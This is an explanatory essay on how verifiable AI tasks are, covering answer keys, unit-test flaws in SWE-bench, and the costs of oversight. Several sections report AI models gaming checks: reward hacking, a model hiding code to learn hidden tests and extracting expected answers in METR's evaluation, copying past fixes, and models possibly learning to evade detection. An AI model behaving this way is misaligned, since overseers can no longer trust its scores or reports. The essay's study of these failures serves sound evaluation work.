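# How Verifiable Tasks Are, from Exact Checking to Contested Judgment, and What This Means for Overseeing AI

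## What makes a task easy or hard to check?

A task's verifiability is how easily someone can find out whether an answer is right or good. Anyone with a calculator can check a sum at once, but testing a claim about what prevents heart disease may take a decade and thousands of volunteers. Some questions have answers that nobody can find out, and others have no answer apart from what a particular person thinks.

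The *ground truth* of a task is the fact or standard that makes an answer correct, whether or not anyone knows it. A *verifier* is any mechanical or human procedure, such as a laboratory assay or an examiner applying a mark scheme, that takes a task and an answer and returns a verdict or a score. An *evaluator* is the person, group or model that judges an answer. *Oversight* means finding out whether an AI system's work is good and acting on the result, in training or in use.

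A verifier can pass a wrong answer (a *false accept*) or fail a right one (a *false reject*). *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, calls for checking programs that are "all-but-guaranteed" to avoid both errors. It advises dropping any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun.

A language model, a program that produces text, first learns by predicting the next word of existing writing, which itself supplies the right word. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead produces many answers to a task, a verifier scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a steady supply of scores. Without them, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the model, and if they are wrong, it makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well.

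The loop needs so many verdicts that their cost matters. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts tasks that a solver or a test run can check with tasks that need human annotators or large models as judges, and treats the expense of such judges as a strict bottleneck on training. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) includes speed and low noise among its five conditions for easy training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers ways to improve verdicts on work that is hard to supervise, such as research, for instance by training judges or by making an AI system point out its important decisions, but expects that human judgment will remain too limited for this to be enough.

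### Three questions and four classes

Does a fact or standard exist independently of the evaluator? Can any available evaluator reach it? At what cost, and after what delay?

In a *judgment task*, no independent standard exists, either because someone's preference or judgment is itself the standard or because competent judges persistently disagree about what the standard should be. In an *inaccessible-fact task*, a determinate right answer exists, but no available evaluator can find it. The remaining tasks are either *easily checkable tasks*, whose answers a mechanical verifier can judge quickly and with almost no effort, or *laborious or delayed tasks*, which take much work or a long wait to check.

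Medicine has examples of all four. If a child weighs 20 kg and the prescribing rule is 15 mg per kilogram, the dose is 300 mg, and pharmacy software can confirm it instantly. The rule is part of the *specification*, the statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. Whether 15 mg per kilogram is a good rule for children is a separate question that takes much more work to answer.

Whether a certain diet cuts deaths from heart disease over ten years also has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. To get it, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to the diet or to their usual food, follow them for ten years and count the deaths. They could measure cholesterol after six months instead, but cholesterol is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, and a diet might improve it without preventing any deaths.

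Some questions have a definite answer that no one can check. If a patient died in 1840 and left no records, a historian can estimate how likely each cause of death is from the diseases common in the town that year, but no one can tell whether "typhoid" is right. Whether an answer can be checked depends on the people and evidence available. If the physician's casebook were found, checking the cause of death would become ordinary archive work.

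The last question is whether another month of life is worth the side effects to this patient. Doctors can estimate how likely the extra month is and how bad the nausea will be, which are questions of fact, but the patient decides how to weigh them, and no outside fact can overrule that decision. Other judgment tasks have no single person whose preference decides. For example, a hospital must choose a principle for ranking patients who need the same organ, and competent ethicists keep disagreeing about which to use. Disagreement alone does not make something a judgment task, since two historians may disagree all their lives about the death of 1840 while agreeing on what would make one of them right.

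How hard a task is to check is therefore separate from how subjective it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists these as two properties of a task. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate an outcome, and subjectivity is how far success is a matter of preference. A client can approve or reject a logo in a second, even though the decision is a matter of preference.

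### Finding an answer and checking one

Many tasks are much harder to solve than to check. To check a finished sudoku, one confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes patience but no insight, whereas solving the puzzle can take a lot of guessing and backtracking. Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives an example from arithmetic: 13,717,421 is the product of 3607 and 3803. One multiplication confirms this, but someone who didn't know the factors and tried the primes in order would reject 503 of them before reaching 3607.

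The pair of factors is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search. University of Waterloo's *P vs. NP* defines a verifier, in the narrow computer science sense, as a machine that reads an input together with a certificate. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of the problem, defines two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check within such a bound. For a question in NP, the answer for an input w is "yes" exactly when there is a certificate y such that |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y) holds, where R is the checking relation and k is a fixed number.

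If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. No one has proved whether the two classes are equal, though Cook reports that most specialists believe they differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a claimed proof, by an Anthropic research model, of a related algebraic conjecture. That proof is a kind of certificate, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepted it. However, by Anthropic's account no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Lean cannot establish that the formal statements match what the paper claims in prose.

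The theory applies only loosely to everyday tasks because it concerns how effort grows with size. A computer solves an ordinary sudoku in a fraction of a second, and the gap between solving and checking opens up as the grids get larger. Certificates can also be one-sided. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a way to give an equally short proof of impossibility for every unsolvable grid. Similarly, one crash proves that a program has a fault, but no single successful run proves that it has none. For designing aircraft wings or composing music, certificates would require an efficient algorithm for "recognizing a good result", and Cook leaves open how far anyone can find one.

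Some tasks are almost as hard to check as to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, found that on some tasks, including factual recall, checking an answer requires essentially the same knowledge as producing it. A model that does not know a date gains little from seeing a candidate date. A sudoku is easier to check because the filled grid contains everything the checker needs.

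*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) uses this gap to divide tasks into three groups: those with subjective verification, those that take less work to check than to solve, and those that take nearly as much work to check as to solve, such as translation. The division is a good guide to whether checking saves effort, but a poorer one to whether checking is feasible, because it puts the 900-digit sum in the third group even though a computer can check it instantly. The death of 1840 doesn't fit into any of the three groups.

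The effort needed to check a claim can vary even within one puzzle. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests whether language models give way to users who push wrong answers, treats this effort as a property of the claim rather than the task. In its example, a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, a single clue may refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, or the solver may have to combine several clues to rule it out.

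### What an answer key changes

Work done in advance can move a task from one class to another. An expert may need an hour to check a solution to a competition mathematics problem from the reasoning alone, but if the final answer is on file, a program only has to compare two numbers. Tests do something similar for code. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material privileged information, meaning information that the supervisor does not know how to derive from the problem and the proposed solution. A trace of a program's run is not privileged, because anyone with the program can generate it, so it only saves the checker labour, whereas an answer key may make an otherwise impossible check possible.

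Producing an answer key still takes work, but it only has to be done once, and a training process can then use the key to check any number of attempts. Similarly, once the ten-year diet trial is finished, anyone can check an answer about that diet in that population by looking up the result, but there is still no key for the next diet. Training with answer keys therefore relies on the hope that what a model learns on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them. A key also doesn't turn a judgment task into a factual one. If a teacher writes down the "correct" ranking of ten poems, a program can instantly compare other rankings with it, but it measures agreement with the teacher.

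### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal taxonomy based on how far a prompt determines its answer. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the output, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of those bits that the prompt settles. Their ratio is the *reliability ceiling*, R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y).

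Whatever the prompt leaves open, Majumdar attributes to missing context of two kinds. Resolvable context exists and someone could in principle supply it: a codebase, a fact in a database, a user's preferences about style. Unresolvable context has no fixed value, because correctness depends on the reader, the cultural moment or taste. Writing δr for the share of uncertainty that resolvable context would remove, and δu for the share that nothing would remove, gives

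1 − R* = δr + δu.

Suppose an answer carries 4 bits of uncertainty, as when sixteen answers are equally likely. The prompt removes 2 bits, obtainable context would remove another 1.5, and nothing can remove the last 0.5. Then R* = 2/4 = 0.5, δr = 1.5/4 = 0.375 and δu = 0.5/4 = 0.125. Adding all the obtainable context to the prompt raises the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.875, and nothing can raise it further.

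A task is *fully verifiable* if both shares, δu and δr, are zero. Majumdar's examples are formal proofs, arithmetic and code with complete specifications. A task is *ideally verifiable* if δu is zero but δr is above zero, as with factual questions and medical diagnosis. Any task with δu above zero, such as creative writing, is *unverifiable*.

| Question | Class by the three questions | Class by δr and δu |
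|---|---|---|
| Dose for a 20 kg child at 15 mg/kg | Cheaply checkable | Fully verifiable |
| Does the diet cut heart deaths over ten years? | Costly or delayed | Ideally verifiable |
| What killed the patient of 1840? | Inaccessible fact | Ideally verifiable |
| Is another month worth the side effects? | Judgment | Ideally verifiable if the patient has a settled preference, otherwise unverifiable |

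The formula puts the diet and the death of 1840 in the same category, the resolvable share. The cause of death fits there awkwardly because nobody can supply it any longer, but it has a fixed value, so it cannot count as subjective. The formula has no term for how hard missing information is to get or whether anyone can still get it, so it does not show an overseer whether an answer will take ten years or never come. Questions in the fully verifiable class can also be hard to answer. The rules of chess determine whether perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so the ceiling for that question is 1, but no one has been able to compute the answer. Majumdar concedes that a fully determined answer may be intractable to compute.

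The central theorem is that no model can exceed R*, whatever its size or design. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information the message lacked. A model computes its output from the prompt, so the output cannot carry more information about Y than the prompt does. The argument is sound, and in practice it means that a larger model cannot make up for a blood test result missing from the prompt.

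But the theorem limits how well a model can produce answers, not how well an evaluator can check them. An evaluator who has the blood test can check a diagnosis that no model could have reliably reached without it. R* is also not a success rate. In the worked example, R* is 0.5 and the prompt leaves 2 bits open. If that means four equally likely candidates, the best possible guess is right one time in four. R* also depends on which outputs count as the same answer. Many different programs can meet one specification, so code reaches a ceiling of 1 only if programs that behave alike count as one answer.

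The equation follows from the definitions once one assumes that the prompt and all the context together fix the answer, so it is closer to bookkeeping than to a discovery. The theorem also does not determine which pieces of context are subjective. The paper further shows that when δu is above zero, no fixed verifier that receives only the prompt and the answer can be perfectly accurate, because different evaluators accept different answers. This does not rule out a verifier that asks the individual patient. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly and that estimating it from limited data is an open problem.

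The paper compares resolvable context to an NP certificate but cautions that the two are not formally equivalent. An NP certificate such as a sudoku solution can be checked against the puzzle alone, and a solver with enough time could work it out from the puzzle. But no amount of computation will extract a missing laboratory result from a prompt, and a checker who has only the prompt cannot tell a real result from an invented one.

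### Tasks that mix the classes

Most real tasks belong to several classes at once. In an essay on a nineteenth-century epidemic, a reader can look up the dates in seconds, but checking the argument that a contaminated well spread the disease takes maps, burial registers and perhaps weeks of work. A claim about what the mayor privately feared cannot be checked if he never told anyone, and the elegance of the prose is a matter of judgment. A single mark for the essay combines all of these, so a higher mark for the next draft might reflect better facts or only smoother sentences.

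Builders of AI systems also face tasks that need different kinds of checking. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a model that carries out tasks on websites, concludes that "no single verifier is sufficient." For tasks that involve finding information, its verifiers mainly check the answer and the evidence for it. For actions such as shopping, they must check the steps the model took and the screenshots along the way.

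Tasks that mix different kinds of steps also appear harder to hand over whole. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rated 18,796 occupational tasks by how far an AI agent could take them over, and the chance of full delegation was highest for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes. Longer tasks tend to include several steps, and a single step that needs human judgment or sign-off rules out full delegation. Language models estimated both the ratings and the task times, so this pattern is weak evidence about actual work.

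## How far can unit tests and answer matching be trusted?

Most mechanical checking of language models uses tests for code, and answer keys for mathematics and factual questions. Anyone who relies on these verifiers inherits their mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How a test suite judges code

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a function must identify leap years, which are the years divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. A tester writes two tests, expecting "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2023. A function that only checks divisibility by 4 passes both but gets 1900 wrong. If the tester adds 1900, a function that also rejects every century year passes all three but gets 2000 wrong.

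Adding the year 2000 to the suite catches that mistake too, but the suite still tests only four of the years the specification covers. A function that merely stored the expected outputs would pass even a suite of four thousand tests. Because a finite suite checks only a sample of the inputs, passing it is evidence of correctness, whereas a proof would cover every input.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring method), applies such tests to real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each task starts from an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature that a developer has since resolved. The developer's fix, called the *gold patch*, is the reference solution.

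OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark is scored. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits). The verifier applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second group already passes on the old code and is rerun to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

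The verifier also needs a small program to read the test log and work out which tests passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this program misread entries that ran over two lines. In one case it recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Such errors affected the lists of required tests in 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that software engineers had already screened for quality. Correcting these errors revealed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

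### Tests that accept wrong code

The developers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix others might submit. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two weaknesses that result. In a *coverage gap*, the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects. In a *semantic blind spot*, the tests run the code but do not check the behaviour that matters.

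In one issue from the UTBoost audit, a curve-fitting function needed to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test only used data with missing values in both. A patch by an IBM system removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The lengths matched in the original test, so the patch passed, but it fails when only x has missing values.

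One blind spot was in a test for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The correct patch converts a database password to text before handing it to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, although they fail if the password is a number.

To find such faults, the SWE-ABS team had a language model write new tests for each issue, then add tests for any relevant lines that the first ones had not run. A model then wrote *mutants*, versions of the gold patch with subtle faults that still pass the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. The first new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the missed lines raised this only to 198, but adding tests against the mutants raised it to 251. Running every relevant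 line therefore helps little unless the tests also check the results closely.

### How many accepted patches are wrong?

For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra tests, ran the gold patch and the submitted patch on them, and reviewed by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in Verified. On those tasks, 170 of 599 accepted patches (28.4%) in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks with known weak tests, so the share of wrong patches that UTBoost found across the benchmark is lower.

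The SWE-ABS audit covered 11,041 accepted patches by the 30 highest-ranked systems on Verified at the end of 2025. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105, about 1%. An audit finds only the errors its own tests expose, so a low count may mean only that the audit was weak.

New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. The headline figure includes these tasks with corrected tests. Excluding them gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total. The same method lowered scores by a similar amount on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

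### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

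In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the issue left open. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the gold patch introduced but the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one developer's fix resolved three issues in a modular arithmetic function, but the task described only one, so models that correctly fixed that one failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

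OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, a sample well suited to finding false rejects but poorly suited to finding false accepts. SWE-ABS examined only patches that had passed, so it could find only false accepts. Neither percentage is an overall error rate for the benchmark.

A test that is too narrow can also reward memory, because a model that has memorised the project's later history can pass it when a programmer without that knowledge would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which Django release the parameter appeared in. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

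OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents, which could run the tests and inspect the code, confirmed 200 (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers reported this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

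The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, but if all the others had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some of those others, perhaps because nearby code suggested the missing detail or because they had seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

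### Why contest problems have better tests

Error rates are much lower on programming contest problems. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers planted bugs in working programs and asked nine models to repair them. They submitted 216 repairs of contest programs to LeetCode, a programming puzzle site with its own full set of hidden tests. All 216 had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. LeetCode rejected 4, or 1.85%. Experienced programmers also read 100 passing repairs and found none wrong. Because the samples are small, the true error rate could be about 0.7% to 4.7% based on the LeetCode results, or up to about 3% based on the programmers' review.

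Contest organisers write tests to reject wrong solutions, but the tests in a software project are not written for that purpose. A contest problem also specifies the input and required output exactly, while a GitHub issue relies heavily on the reader's knowledge of the project.

Repairing a program is also easier to check than writing one, because most of the code is already right and the tests only need to catch the changes. The four rejected repairs fit this explanation, though four is a small sample. On average, only 25% of their edits counted as necessary, compared with 45% for the accepted repairs. For contest programs that models write from scratch, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101, which is still about a third of the SWE-ABS figure.

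### Comparing an answer with a key

A program that marks a mathematics answer first extracts the final answer from the model's text, for instance by reading whatever follows an agreed phrase. It then converts this answer and the answer key to a common form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 match, and checks whether they are equal. It marks a correct answer wrong if the model leaves out the agreed phrase, adds a unit or writes "one half".

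*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that unstated assumptions about answer format lower measured performance by 5.3%. Stating the format in the task prevents most cases where a correct answer is rejected for its format.

A looser method accepts any response that contains the key. This allows for extra words, but it also accepts "it was not 1912" when the key is 1912, and a model can pass by listing every plausible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in text matching raised scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

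A similar problem arises when a verifier compares the final state of a system with the expected one. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, includes requests that an airline's agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the correct final state is an unchanged booking. A program that always returned an empty response passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a system built on GPT-4o did.

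A language model can serve as the matcher, and it will treat "one half" and 0.5 as the same answer. But its accuracy varies between subjects, and text in an answer can steer the model towards a pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a model's self-consistency and its agreement with human markers before relying on its verdicts.

Even perfect answer matching checks only the final answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. In reinforcement learning, that answer earns the same reward as a valid derivation, so training also encourages the bad method. Rewarding correct guesses likewise encourages guessing. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only once in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

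The answer key may be wrong, in which case the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had to issue a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of mathematics problems so hard that few people can check the answer keys.

Errors in a key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong. A model that truly solves half the problems fails on 52.5% of them, and only about one failure in twenty is due to the key. A model that solves 98% fails on 6.9%, and about 71% of those failures are due to the key. (Both figures assume that the model never makes the same mistake as the key.)

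### What a pass is worth

The audits of accepted patches measure the share of passing answers that are wrong, whereas the *false accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that pass. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often the model is right.

Let s be the share of tasks that the model truly solves, a the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. The probability that a passing answer is right is

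s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a].

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If a model solves 20% of tasks, 200 of every 1,000 answers are right, and 190 of those pass. Of the 800 wrong answers, 80 pass, so 190 of the 270 passing answers, or 70%, are right. If the model solves only 2% of tasks, 19 right answers pass along with 98 wrong ones, and 16% of passing answers are right.

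| Tasks truly solved | Measured score | Passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.7% | 16% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 70% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 99% |

With these error rates, the measured score is too high for any model that solves less than two-thirds of the tasks and too low for any model that solves more. The score also understates the progress of weaker models. A model that goes from solving 2% of the tasks to 20% solves ten times as many, but its measured score rises only from 11.7% to 27%.

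The same reasoning gives a false accept rate for the SWE-ABS result. The top system passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks and the stronger ones on 311. If the stronger tests are right, 83 of its 394 passes were wrong, or 21%. The system produced at most 189 wrong patches in total, so the original tests accepted at least 44% of them. A verifier can thus seem fairly reliable because four out of five passes are correct, even though it catches little more than half of the mistakes.

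### Why optimisation finds a verifier's errors

Reinforcement learning makes a verifier's errors more common. Suppose a model tries a set of hard tasks many times with the verifier from the table, and starts out solving 2% of them. About five wrong answers then pass for each correct one. Training reinforces every answer that passes, right or wrong. If that ratio holds, the score climbs towards 100% while about 84% of the answers are wrong.

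The proportions may also get worse, because a correct solution usually takes different work on each task, while a trick such as reading the expected output from a file may work on hundreds of tasks and earn a reward on each. The false accept rate therefore depends on which wrong answers people or models submit, as well as on the verifier. A verifier that accepts 10% of ordinary mistakes can accept close to 100% of the wrong answers submitted after a long search for ones that pass.

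Trying repeatedly has a similar effect without any training. If each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten passes. Real attempts aren't independent, because they all face the same gaps in the test suite, so on some tasks nearly every wrong answer of a certain kind passes and on others none does.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the verifier without doing the task as intended. It doesn't require intent to deceive. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, ran each submission on random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a correct program. Some of the inputs could not reveal mistakes. The function relu, for example, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so a program that always returns zero gives the right answer on every negative input. Zhu and colleagues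 found that inadequate tests of this kind inflated KernelBench scores by 31 percentage points. KernelBench also left the correct outputs in the chip's memory, where a submission could read them.

These flaws matter more now that developers use tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, found that 24 of 39 representative models for resolving software issues, released between February 2025 and May 2026, used reinforcement learning. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that only their stronger tests had rejected. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow work, but they did not compare models trained with and without test-based rewards, so the cause is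 still uncertain.

### Measuring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, got three very different estimates of the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and each has a clear criterion that a program can check.

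METR counts a model as cheating when it gains by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

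METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most then have no data. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

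METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

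METR looks for cheating by flagging suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review those runs. This process is itself an imperfect verifier. A cheat that nobody notices counts as a success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high. METR adds that if later models show less visible misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

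### How to repair a verifier

The most direct fix is to add tests. SWE-ABS spent about $5 for each task in which its tests caught at least one wrong patch, compared with $80 for UTBoost. But the method needs a reference solution, and it can produce tests that are too narrow. To reduce this risk, SWE-ABS has a model write alternative patches that behave like the reference, then loosens any test that rejects them.

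Benchmark builders can also test the verifier with answers they already know to be right or wrong. A reference solution should pass, and a program that does nothing should score zero. The second check would have immediately exposed the 38% that a do-nothing program scored on τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues recommend both checks, as well as keeping the expected answers out of the model's reach and clearing leftover data between tasks. They applied their full list of recommendations to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

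Another safeguard is a second set of tests that training never uses. If a model's score rises on the training tests but not on these *held-out* tests, the model has probably learned something specific to the training tests. Held-out tests only work if the model can't access them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits show that leaving them out of the prompt isn't enough. They can also miss the same errors as the training tests, especially if the same person or model wrote both. Developers who train on the held-out tests, or use them to choose between versions of a model, also start to optimise against them. Yu and colleagues propose training on their strengthened tests, which would improve the reward but make those tests weaker evidence of progress.

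Human spot checks can catch flaws that no test covers. They should include answers that passed, since reviewing only failures will not reveal wrong answers that the tests accepted. If reviewers read n randomly chosen passing answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate among passing answers is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of passing answers are wrong therefore takes about 300 reviews with no errors found. Reviewers must start again after the model is trained further, because its mistakes may have changed.

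Reviewers do better when they judge individual answers than when they judge whole test suites. OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the tests and descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, yet SWE-ABS found that the tests in half of the tasks still accepted wrong patches. To approve a suite, a reviewer has to imagine every mistake a patch might contain, whereas a reviewer reading a finished patch only has to find the mistakes in it. Maintainers may also reject a patch for reasons that no test covers, such as needless changes to working code. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time when repairing planted bugs, but only about 40% of its edits counted as necessary.

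## What happens when checking an answer costs more than producing it?

A test suite runs in minutes, but a person may need an hour to read a patch closely, and a language model can write several more patches in that time. No test suite covers a market report or a contract, so careful reading may be the only check.

### Why checking can be the harder job

Brandolini's law, an adage named after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. The number is a rule of thumb, but one reason for the imbalance is that each claim has to be checked separately. If a model takes a minute to write a report containing 40 factual claims, and a reader needs three minutes to look up each one, checking the report takes two hours. Even if each claim independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is only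 about 67%, so the reader can't safely skip any of them.

Other answers are short but omit the work that produced them. An engineer who receives the thickness of a beam without the calculation has to redo the calculation to check it. Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing on the page points to them. A reader can look up every trial that a medical review cites and not notice that it leaves out the largest one. Finding the missing trial requires an independent list of trials, and compiling that list is most of the work of writing the review.

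Some answers must also hold for every input. An attacker needs to find only one sequence of keystrokes that gets past a password system, while the checker has to show that no such sequence exists.

### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it, even though it is for problems like Sudoku and factoring. His example is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

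Critics object that the comparison is between writing one easy program and checking all possible programs. A customer who wants a program that halts can accept only programs that obviously do, such as those without loops or recursive calls, and reject the rest. Suppose a supplier delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The customer can ask for a different program instead of settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

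The producer may also have information that makes the answer easy to check. Confirming that a 600-digit number is the product of two primes appears to require finding the primes, but a producer who made the number by multiplying two primes can supply them as a certificate.

Wentworth answers that the trouble comes from adversaries. A supplier who wants to deceive a customer will look for an unsafe program that seems obviously safe to that customer. One critic replies that the customer can still get help, because confirming a security hole that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Training AI systems to criticise each other's work relies on the same hope. But confirming one hole after another never establishes that none remain. Wentworth adds that a shortage of known flaws that people cannot confirm is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, since people would rarely recognise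 one even when shown it. He cites juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's arguments and are still unreliable, though his critic suspects that juries go wrong mostly for other reasons.

The halting example refutes a universal law, but it matters little for ordinary delegation, where the person who sets the task can decide what to accept. The disagreement matters most when a producer might be hiding a flaw and the customer needs to know there isn't one. Sending back anything unclear still protects the customer, but few large programs are simple enough to pass, so the customer would have to do without most of them.

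### When delegation saves time

A user should compare the time it takes to check a model's answer with the time it would take to do the task without the model. If an answer takes 40 minutes to check, it matters little that the model wrote it in a minute.

Let h be the time to do the task oneself, g the time to instruct the AI system, v the time to check its answer, and p the chance that the answer is acceptable. Someone who delegates spends g + v, and with probability 1 − p must then do the task anyway. The expected time is g + v + (1 − p)h, which is less than h when

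g + v < p × h.

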